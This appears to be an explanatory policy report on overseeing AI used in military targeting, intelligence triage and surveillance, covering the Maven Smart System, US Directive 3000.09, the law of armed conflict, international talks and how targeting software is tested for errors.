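# Overseeing AI in military targeting, intelligence triage and surveillance

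## What these systems do and how much they are left to decide

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect more imagery, intercepted messages and location data than their staff can examine, and over the past decade they have turned to artificial intelligence to work through it. Some of the software only sorts this material, some proposes people and objects to attack, and some monitors whole towns. Oversight here means keeping the use of this software lawful and within what it can reliably do. It includes deciding which rules apply, testing the software, limiting its use, checking its output before anyone acts on it, and investigating what went wrong afterwards. The difficulty of oversight depends a good deal on how much the software decides before a person reviews its output.

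### Triage, targeting support and surveillance

Triage is the automated sorting of intelligence, which determines what an analyst sees and in what order. If an agency intercepts more Arabic messages than its linguists can read, a language model can translate them, and software can move the ones that seem to mention weapons to the top of the queue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described such a case in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, drawing on an Associated Press investigation. By her account, an Israeli system mistook "payment" for "payload" and people were added to a target list as a result, though someone caught the mistake.

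Targeting support helps a military staff find possible targets, rank them and match weapons to them. For example, software marks a vehicle in a satellite image, an officer agrees that it is a missile launcher, and the system suggests which aircraft and bomb to send. A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a person or object.

Surveillance follows people or places over time. A military might draw an electronic boundary around a building, log every phone that crosses it, and use the log to pick out the phones that come back each week.

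In practice, one workflow feeds into the next. The phone log becomes evidence about the phone's owner, a triage tool shows the owner's messages to an analyst, and the analyst nominates the owner as a target. A fault in surveillance software can therefore lead to a strike, even if nobody bought that software for targeting.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to sort information or recommend action to a person who formally decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six functions of these systems: taking in data of all kinds, generating information for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing a common picture of the situation, and connecting directly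 to other military systems. Automation and direct connection let the software do more than advise. For example, once a person approves a target, the software can itself send the fire order to an artillery unit.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes one, a small drone tested over a Swedish range in January 2026. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and started it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Such weapons predate current AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar emitters and attacks them, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the Patriot and Aegis air defences of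 the 1980s could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on.

Officials and lawyers often describe the difference in terms of a loop. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) explains that "human in the loop" means a person is directly involved in a process, while "human on the loop" means a person oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders similarly distinguish AI that supports an attack from AI that controls one.

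Khlaaf considers the separation between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. She told Democracy Now! that a human reviewer corrects nothing if they approve whatever the software proposes under the pressure of combat. This is a fair objection to treating the label "decision support" as proof of safety. The label still has some use, because states write different rules for the two categories. The US Department of Defense, for example, has a policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09.

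### The targeting cycle, step by step

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to assessing the strike. One common US model has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* uses a similar sequence to explain why Ukraine invests in AI data processing as well as weapons.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides the cycle differently, into sensor and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. Airwars, a non-profit that studies how military operations affect civilians, published this interactive report with the AI Now Institute in July 2026. Both organisations criticise military AI. In the report's fictional scenario, an advanced military watches a town in a neighbouring country from which enemy forces have launched attacks.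 Airwars says the technology in the story is real and in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but the time limits and scores are invented. The story is good evidence of how such software fits together, but it is no evidence of how any particular army behaves.

At the sensor and data stage, algorithms scan satellite images for change. In the story, they flag twelve unusual sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. People choose where to point the sensors and can reject a flag. They may need to, because anomaly detectors can be poor at distinguishing a threat from ordinary variation, and the trucks could as easily be delivering food.

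Surveillance of the centre is then largely automated. The military tracks every phone that enters, and software logs dozens of visits a day. When one phone sends a text, the system intercepts and translates it. The analyst decides to look further and wants to question the translation. The analyst can see the original text but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The translated words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol.

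Next, the system uses telecoms records to match the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man, and scores from one to ten how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. He scores seven, the threshold at which the system classes someone as a member, and the analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject that rating. The evidence includes two Facebook posts that may endorse the opposing army's actions, six calls to its members in two weeks, and three journeys near one of its bases. All of this would also fit a civilian whose brother is in that army. The analyst runs short of time, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating. The system then generates an intelligence report, and the unit's command signs off and sends a drone.

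During selection, the drone's software recognises trucks and crates and classifies four figures as males of military age from their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with the recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows. In a real campaign, planners also match weapons to targets at this stage. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe US air planners pairing each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew and a refuelling plan. They argue that AI could handle the scheduling, much as parcel companies route deliveries, while planners continue to make the judgements. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimates, which predict harm to people and property near the target, among the other tasks that AI tools now support. A commander can still refuse the target, ask for a smaller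 weapon or wait.

During the strike, software can pass the approved order to the weapon or help steer a drone. Jamming satellite navigation can degrade the models that drones may use at this stage, according to Antipov (2026) in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, a Russian trade-press account of the Airwars report. A person gives the order and can call off the attack if the weapon and the communications link allow it.

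Assessment is the last step in the cycle. AI tools can sort mission reports and imagery to estimate the damage. People judge whether the strike hit its intended target and whether it harmed civilians. In US air planning, these results are used to draw up the next list of targets, so a wrong assessment can introduce an error at the start of the next cycle.

How long a person has at any of these steps varies enormously. For targets that planners know well ahead, the US air tasking cycle runs to 72 hours, with separate stages for nomination, choice of weapon and the writing of orders. For dynamic targets, those that nobody had planned for, a small number of aircraft wait on call and the same judgements have to fit into far less time. Airwars chose an urgent case, the kind in which human review is weakest. (Human review, here and throughout, means only that a person checks a machine's output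 before anyone acts on it; the check may be a poor one.)

Antipov also claims in his headline that AI runs four of the six stages of a strike, and in his opening that people fully control only two. Further down, he attributes the count to a recent book on US military AI, which he does not name, and limits it to some operations. In those operations, people took a direct part in two stages and partly supervised another, so only the remaining three, not four, ran automatically. The count also does not describe the Airwars scenario, where an analyst acts in surveillance, identification and selection, and a commander approves the drone. People are present at most steps of that scenario but lack the time, the language or the underlying evidence to change the outcome, and adding another person to the chain would not solve this.

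### The Maven Smart System

The best documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast conversation between a former Pentagon official and a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the project, describes the problem Project Maven was meant to solve. In one example, five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. The project began with computer vision, software that picks out and names objects in an image.

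Google, the first main technology partner, did not renew its contract in 2018 after protests by its employees. Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who led the project, then took a larger idea to the data company Palantir. He wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. According to Manson, some of Cukor's team opposed this move from labelling video to supporting attacks.

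Maven now combines drone video, satellite images, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Manson gives the latest public count as 179 data feeds. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that yellow boxes on the user's screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A tool called AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or other weapons platform, and which munition, to assign to each target. After a person approves, Maven can transmit the target and the fire order to the Army's artillery control system. Language models were added later. According to Manson, the computer vision looks for objects, while Claude, Anthropic's language model, speeds up the work between a detection and a decision.

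When the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. When Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, US staff in Europe found that the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks, and had companies retrain them overnight. By the end of that year, the corps had put Maven at the centre of its targeting. The claim most often made for Maven, that 20 people did targeting work that had needed 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, dates from this period.

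The comparison is between one corps in 2022 and a wartime operation nineteen years earlier. Sensors, networks and procedures all changed in between, so AI can't account for the whole difference. The comparison also covers only the number of staff, not how many targets were correct. It is still an impressive rough measure of how much labour such a system can remove, and it explains a good part of the military's enthusiasm.

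The US military has adopted Maven quickly. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran the system, put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. US forces used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which they struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. The agency's director also announced that Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that no person had handled.

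On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo that set out to make Maven a program of record by 30 September. Unlike an experiment, a program of record has its own line in the department's multi-year budget. According to Tom's Hardware, the ceiling on the Maven contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. The memo also put the Army in charge of Maven's contracts and moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). That office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. A January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already given it the job of removing barriers to the data that such systems need, so it is responsible for both overseeing Maven and helping similar systems spread.

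### Operational latitude

Maven contains several kinds of software, and they don't all have the same operational latitude. Operational latitude is how much a system may select, rank, infer or pass on without a person or a fixed rule checking that step.

A no-strike list leaves the software almost nothing to decide. Staff enter the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other protected places, and the software blocks any nominated target within a set distance of one. This is a deterministic constraint, a fixed rule that gives the same result every time. An inspector can read the rule and test whether it blocks a hospital's coordinates. The rule can still fail if the list is out of date, but a person can check the list for that. A blue outline around a protected place on the operator's screen is weaker than a block, because it informs the operator but lets the nomination go forward.

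A statistical classifier is left more to decide. It turns a person's data, or an image, into a score and flags whatever reaches a threshold. Programmers supply examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores fit those answers, so no one writes down what makes someone a fighter. An inspector can easily read the threshold (seven out of ten, in Christo's case) but learns very little from it. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 200 are fighters, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the fighters while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so nearly three in four people on its list are false positives, meaning people wrongly flagged as fighters. An inspector can't find that proportion in the code, because it depends partly on what share of the town's adults are fighters.

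Some classifiers are easier to inspect than others. Airwars mentions decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a person could read a small one from top to bottom. It also mentions random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. The vision models used for object detection have far too many numerical weights for anyone to follow. Even with the small tree, a reader would learn which questions it uses but not whether the answers indicate membership of an armed group.

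A language model that writes a summary has no threshold. It builds its text piece by piece from learned probabilities, and it can invent a detail, lose distinctions in a dialect or leave out a sentence that would have cleared someone. It may also word the same material differently on a second run. A commander who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing. Manson describes one safeguard, having the model check its answer before delivering it, but the model produces that check by the same sort of process as the answer.

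An agent here is software built on a language model that carries out several steps by itself. If asked to find out who uses a building, it might choose which databases to search, follow up some names and drop others, draft a target nomination and pass the draft to the next system. Each choice affects the later ones. If five steps were each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right about 77 percent of the time. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy includes a project, Agent Network, for using AI to carry out steps of the targeting cycle.

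Nobody can approve a classifier, a language model or an agent by reading its rules, because its output depends on learned numbers and the data it receives. Overseers can instead test its behaviour on realistic cases, and put people or fixed rules at the points where an error would do most harm. How much a system is left to decide also depends on how people use its output. A system that produces risk scores decides little if an analyst with an afternoon and the original messages must confirm each score, but a great deal if the scores feed directly into a target list.

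### The case for these systems, and the case against

The military case for these systems starts with the volume of data. As early as 2010 the US Air Force worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", a phrase that appears in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*. Analysts who can't look at most of the material will miss information, including some that bears on civilians. Manson reports that Maven's algorithms began to detect people in footage whom human screeners had missed.

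Speed matters because targets move. In 1991 Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and could be miles away by the time US radar had located the launch site. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the 72-hour air tasking cycle repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because targets already on file suddenly became urgent and the plan could not accommodate them. Bateman says on the podcast that a country under attack may survive because of such tools, and that China would certainly use them in an assault on Taiwan.

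The case for these systems is also partly humanitarian. People make terrible targeting errors without AI. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software doesn't tire, and it can keep one current version of a target list where staffs now use spreadsheets and slides. Mismatched versions of these create a risk of killing civilians or friendly troops, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The humanitarian argument is plausible but less well supported than the rest of the case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write of a "presumption" that AI will improve decisions as well as accelerate them.

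The critics' first worry is that errors can spread through a chain of models, because each model works on the output of the one before. A mistranslation can raise a risk score, and that score can support a nomination, while the analyst at the end sees no sign of the error. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that such errors can cascade undetected and that faster systems leave people less chance to notice them. War also produces conditions that no training data covered, such as the snow in Ukraine.

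If software cuts an hour's job to a minute, a staff can spend the other 59 minutes checking the target or processing 59 more. The technology does not determine which they do. Bateman recalls that the Pentagon has been misled by body counts before, and Manson sees the danger in believing that striking more targets is all a war requires.

It can also be hard to establish who is responsible. Hehir writes that, after reports that AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024 had killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. An army that cannot determine this can't learn from the error or answer to the victims. Surveillance also burdens people who are never attacked. Residents of a conflict zone rarely know which apps, cameras or phone records are used to score them, and they have no obvious way to correct the score.

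The two sides disagree less about what the software does than about whether human review works at the speed the software makes possible. That is partly a question of fact, and several groups of people are in a position to look into it:

- Commanders decide what a system may do in their operations, and approve or refuse its nominations.
- Legal advisers judge whether a proposed attack is lawful, and whether the evidence supports it.
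- Testers measure how often the software is wrong before and during use.
- Inspectors inside government check whether units follow the rules and look into complaints.
- Auditors examine records and spending, if the records exist.
- Legislatures write the law, control the money and can demand reports.
- Courts can rule on legality when a case reaches them, which secrecy often prevents.

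## Deciding which rules apply

The rules a system must meet depend first on whether it is a weapon, part of a weapon or a tool that supplies information. Weapons are subject to legal and safety reviews and, in the United States, a policy on autonomy. Information tools mostly fall under the general law on how armies fight, plus a changing set of memos and principles.

### Weapon, part of a weapon or information tool

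Whether a system is classed as a weapon can affect how much legal review it faces. Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete the legal review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. These are the September terms. Hegseth has since reissued the guidance, as Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, but any programme manager who is short of time has a reason to prefer that a system not be classed as a weapon.

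The label doesn't always belong to the product. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), use the Patriot missile system as their example. It has a manual and an auto-fire mode, so a crew can move it from one category to the other by changing a setting. Blanchard and Bruun recommend looking at the conditions of use, the system's connections to other equipment and the rules on who authorises what. For an overseer, that comes down to questions like these:

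- In any of its modes, can the software fire or steer a weapon without a further human decision?
- Does its output go straight to a weapon, or does a person have to carry it there?
- What use did the lawyers and testers approve, and do units still use it that way?
- Who chose the label, and what would a different label have cost them?

The answers also determine which errors to guard against. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. Its controls therefore limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and may let an operator shut it down. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person acts on the output. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that controls on such software must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. Software that points a gun for an operator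 needs both kinds of control.

If a policy sorts systems by autonomy alone, some of the more predictable software can get the closest scrutiny. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to legislate on military AI, points out that older autonomous weapons such as the Patriot and Aegis run on fixed if-then rules. Engineers can trace why those weapons fired, but they can't reliably trace why a learned model made a recommendation.

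### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the Defense Department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies the policy to "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", including armed platforms with a crew on board or a remote operator. The directive covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, even if they contain no AI, but it does not cover military AI in general.

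The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report from May 2026, notes that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. This can reasonably be defended because one fixed standard would not suit both a ship's crew, who may have no time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, and staff planning to bomb a house, who usually have hours. But it gives inspectors no defined level to measure against. The requirement also concerns design, so a system could meet it even if its operators approve everything it proposes.

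Autonomous weapons face a further step. Senior officials must review them before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies, as the Department of Defense explained in 2023. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles and the like against incoming attack, and fire only at objects;
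- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode that shoots down missiles aimed at a base would be exempt from the review. A drone like the one tested in Sweden, which picked out an armoured vehicle and bombed it, would need the review if it were American.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told Lyngaas that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". But when the 2023 version came out, Michael Horowitz, then in charge of Pentagon policy on emerging capabilities, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The department can approve a weapon with nobody in the loop if the weapon passes review. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, and Breaking Defense found that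 it added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

Stand-alone software that only recommends targets probably falls outside the directive. A program that ranks names on an analyst's screen, for example, is not a function in a weapon system on any ordinary reading.

The directive covers recommenders that are built into a weapon. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or prioritize selected ones, provided the operator still decides what to engage.

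Maven is harder to place, because it can send an approved target and a fire order to the Army's artillery. A lawyer could argue that Maven and the gun now operate as one weapon system, or that Maven merely passes on a human order, as a radio would. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole software "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right, but accepts that the definitions would have to change first. This suggests that the current text does not clearly reach Maven. Even if it did, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects each target, and so would avoid the senior review. (Some members of Congress have proposed bills to widen the directive.)

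On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version since, so the January 2023 text is the latest public one. An overseer should check the department's directives website before relying on that text.

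### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies whatever the software is called. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where in the targeting cycle an army may use AI. The question is whether people who relied on the software could still do what the law requires of them. Much of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its core rules as customary law that binds every state.

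The rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters, other people taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Under the Protocol, if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. There is no score at which doubt ends. In the Airwars scenario, the fictional software gave Christo seven out of ten. That score was one piece of evidence about him, and it did not necessarily mean a 70 percent chance that he was a fighter. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that operators who cannot see how unreliable such an inference is cannot comply with the rule.

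Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that nine people are in a building, but no measurement can settle whether nine deaths would be excessive for the sake of destroying a radio mast, because that is a value judgement. The estimate can also be too low, which makes an attack look more acceptable than it is. Software that counts people by their phones, for example, will miss small children.

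Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, including how long the attacker has. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot adopt a method that leaves no time for checking and then use the lack of time as its excuse. An army could reply that speed is a legitimate military aim, because a mobile launcher may leave within minutes. Both arguments are sound for some targets, so an overseer can ask who set the deadline for each strike. With the mobile launcher, its crew did. But if a warehouse has been on file for a week and an officer gets three minutes to approve the strike because the software has produced 300 other nominations that day, the attacker's own staff set the deadline.

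Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) applies the duty of precautions to Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that software described as merely helpful now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Their case study is based on published reports, so it is better evidence of how the law could fail than of what happened in a given strike.

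Commanders remain responsible throughout. The Pentagon told Lyngaas that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the same report that after a mistaken strike, an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI behind it. A commander would probably be unable to answer without knowing roughly how often the system is wrong in conditions like those of the strike. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when developers, testers and analysts have all shaped the output, which Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem".

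### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. Whether decision-support software needs one is disputed, because it is unsettled whether such software counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers software a means of warfare if it is integrated into a weapon platform, and a method if it influences how forces use weapons. States have yet to address the question systematically.

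The Committee's reading has the advantage of taking an error's effects into account, since a bad target nomination can kill people just as a faulty fuse can. Its weakness is that many things influence how forces use weapons, including weather forecasts and spreadsheets of fuel stocks. A workable compromise would be to review software that nominates targets, estimates civilian harm or matches weapons to targets, because the law itself regulates these judgements.

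No treaty requires the United States to conduct legal reviews of weapons, but its own policy does. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say that customary international law arguably requires all states to conduct these reviews. They also explain why a single review before deployment works badly for AI. Developers may have built the software for civilian use, and both the model and its use can change after approval. For example, a lawyer who had approved Maven as a video tool would not have assessed its later use in targeting.

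Assaad and Dorsey concede that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly nominate people and buildings as targets, could in principle pass an Article 36 review. That lowers the stakes of the dispute. They think the main problem is how the army uses the systems, especially the speed and the number of targets. This makes sense, because a careful staff with enough time could use almost any recommender lawfully. A review would still require someone to record the intended use and known limits, which an inspector could later compare with what units actually do.

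### US principles, memos and strategies

Stand-alone decision support probably falls outside Directive 3000.09, so less binding documents matter more there. The oldest still in use are the AI ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data, and "governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles were added to Directive 3000.09 in its 2023 revision, so they have the directive's authority for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but only the weaker authority of a departmental policy statement for a recommender outside the directive.

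Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, set out the Responsible AI tenets in a May 2021 memo. They concern the department's internal arrangements, such as governance, acquisition, user trust and staff training. Such a memo is an order to officials, but it is not a Department of Defense instruction, which would set out standing procedures and name who carries out each one. A later memo can quickly replace it, and outsiders cannot sue to enforce it.

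Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, by contrast, calls for adopting AI at "wartime speed" and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Americans for Responsible Innovation reads the department's recent strategies as a deliberate judgement that the benefits of AI-enabled autonomy outweigh the risks of rapid adoption. The strategy sets priorities and does not by itself cancel the ethical principles, but an official choosing between meeting a deadline and doing a longer review knows that the secretary has asked for speed.

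The US government has withdrawn some firmer limits, which were among the most specific it had set on decision support. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and a companion framework prohibited certain uses. Agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader, or track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and full of "ideological mandates". An overseer can no longer rely on NSM-25 to rule out these uses, and would have to find the same limits in an agency's own rules or in statute.

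The replacement, NSPM-11, appears to be less detailed on this point. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government, lists a prohibition on AI for "unlawful surveillance" and states that commanders and agency heads remain responsible. The prohibition adds little, since the law already forbids unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, complains that agencies receive little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that NSPM-11 also orders a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, so more detail may follow.

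Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military approved a revised, unclassified joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. In a new chapter on the future, the drafters foresee a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and say the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. They also warn of serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not contain.

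The chapter describes a possible future and does not permit anything today. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. But the latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check current practice against current doctrine.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

British rules depend less on whether a system is a weapon. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies to AI across British defence, including decision support. It requires teams to assess ethical risks and names senior people who must answer for them. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to carry out Article 36 reviews. However, the ministry polices its own directive, and British forces want speed too. In a 2025 exercise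 in Estonia they tested Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system. Human Rights Watch notes that its promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

NATO has had principles for the responsible use of AI since 2021, covering lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and bias. Each member applies them through its own law and procedures. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so officers working side by side may use the same software under different national rules. A member that accepts the Red Cross reading of Article 36 would have to review the software before using it, while another may require no review.

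The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act can apply to police use of a face-matching tool that an army also uses. The Act can therefore place stricter duties on software that helps police identify suspects in minor crimes than on software that helps an army select targets.

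### The UN talks and SIPRI's three options

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The main forum is a group of governmental experts in Geneva, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons. It is due to report to that treaty's review conference in November 2026. States still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. The group's mandate does not expressly cover software that only advises.

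A newer, broader series of talks covers military AI in general. States and other participants met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. A moratorium would prevent errors while the rules are missing, but armies that already depend on such software are unlikely to accept one. "The basis for" would also need a definition, because it is unclear whether the phrase would cover a program that finds one photograph among a million that an analyst then studies for a day.

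Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision support and consider any of them justifiable. One is to bring it into the existing talks on autonomous weapons. The best argument for this is that the two categories overlap. If the rules cover only autonomous weapons, a state can avoid them by adding an officer who approves every recommendation without looking. Participants in the talks have also built up years of expertise on how people control machines. But the experts' group holding the talks has mostly stayed neutral about technology, so it might neglect problems specific to AI. Decision support also includes logistics and forecasting, which could take up too much of the agenda.

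States could instead start a separate process for decision support. The main legal worry about an autonomous weapon is whether its user can foresee and control what it will do, whereas for decision support it is how far a person may rely on a machine's advice when making a legal judgement. The weapons talks have given this second question little attention. A separate process could also draw on experience from medicine and policing, and consider the human rights questions that mass data collection raises. It would take years and require new expertise, and it might produce rules that contradict those for weapons.

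The remaining option is to take no specific approach and leave decision support to the wider talks on military AI. Blanchard and Bruun see flexibility as its advantage. A stronger argument for adding no new rules at all is that a commander has the same duty to verify a target whether the tip comes from software, an informant or a map. If the problem with Lavender and Gospel is how an army uses them, the existing law on precautions already covers it. Governments would then do better to enforce that law than to spend a decade defining a technology that will have changed by the time they agree.

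This is a good argument against new rules on what armies may attack, but a less convincing one against new rules on testing and records. An investigator can't tell whether a commander's reliance on a system was reasonable without knowing its error rates and having an audit trail. An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system produced, who saw it and what they did. The law of armed conflict does not spell out what an army must measure or which records it must keep. States could agree on such requirements without changing the law on who or what may be attacked.

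## Testing systems before use and monitoring them afterwards

A commander who relies on a targeting system needs to know roughly how often it is wrong. A few checks can show this for a fixed rule such as a no-strike block. But a learned model may recognise one tank and miss another that looks much the same to a person, so testers have to estimate its error rate from many test cases.

### What a test has to measure

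A single accuracy figure is of little use to an overseer. Suppose testers show a detector 1,000 images, 50 of which contain a missile launcher. Software that never flagged anything would be right about the other 950 images, so it would be 95 percent accurate and useless. Testers therefore need to count misses and false positives separately. A missed launcher may go on to fire at friendly troops, while a false positive may get a lorry driver killed. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but adds false positives, so a vendor can improve whichever figure the contract mentions at the expense of the other. (Whether a given rate of false positives is tolerable also depends on how rare real targets are.)

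An average error rate can hide the conditions in which a system performs badly. If a detector misses 5 percent of the vehicles in 900 clear images and 60 percent of those in 100 snowy ones, its overall miss rate is about 10 percent. A commander who saw only the overall rate might rely on the detector in snow, where it misses most vehicles. Testers need separate rates for each kind of terrain, weather and sensor that could plausibly change the result, and for an enemy who uses camouflage and decoys.

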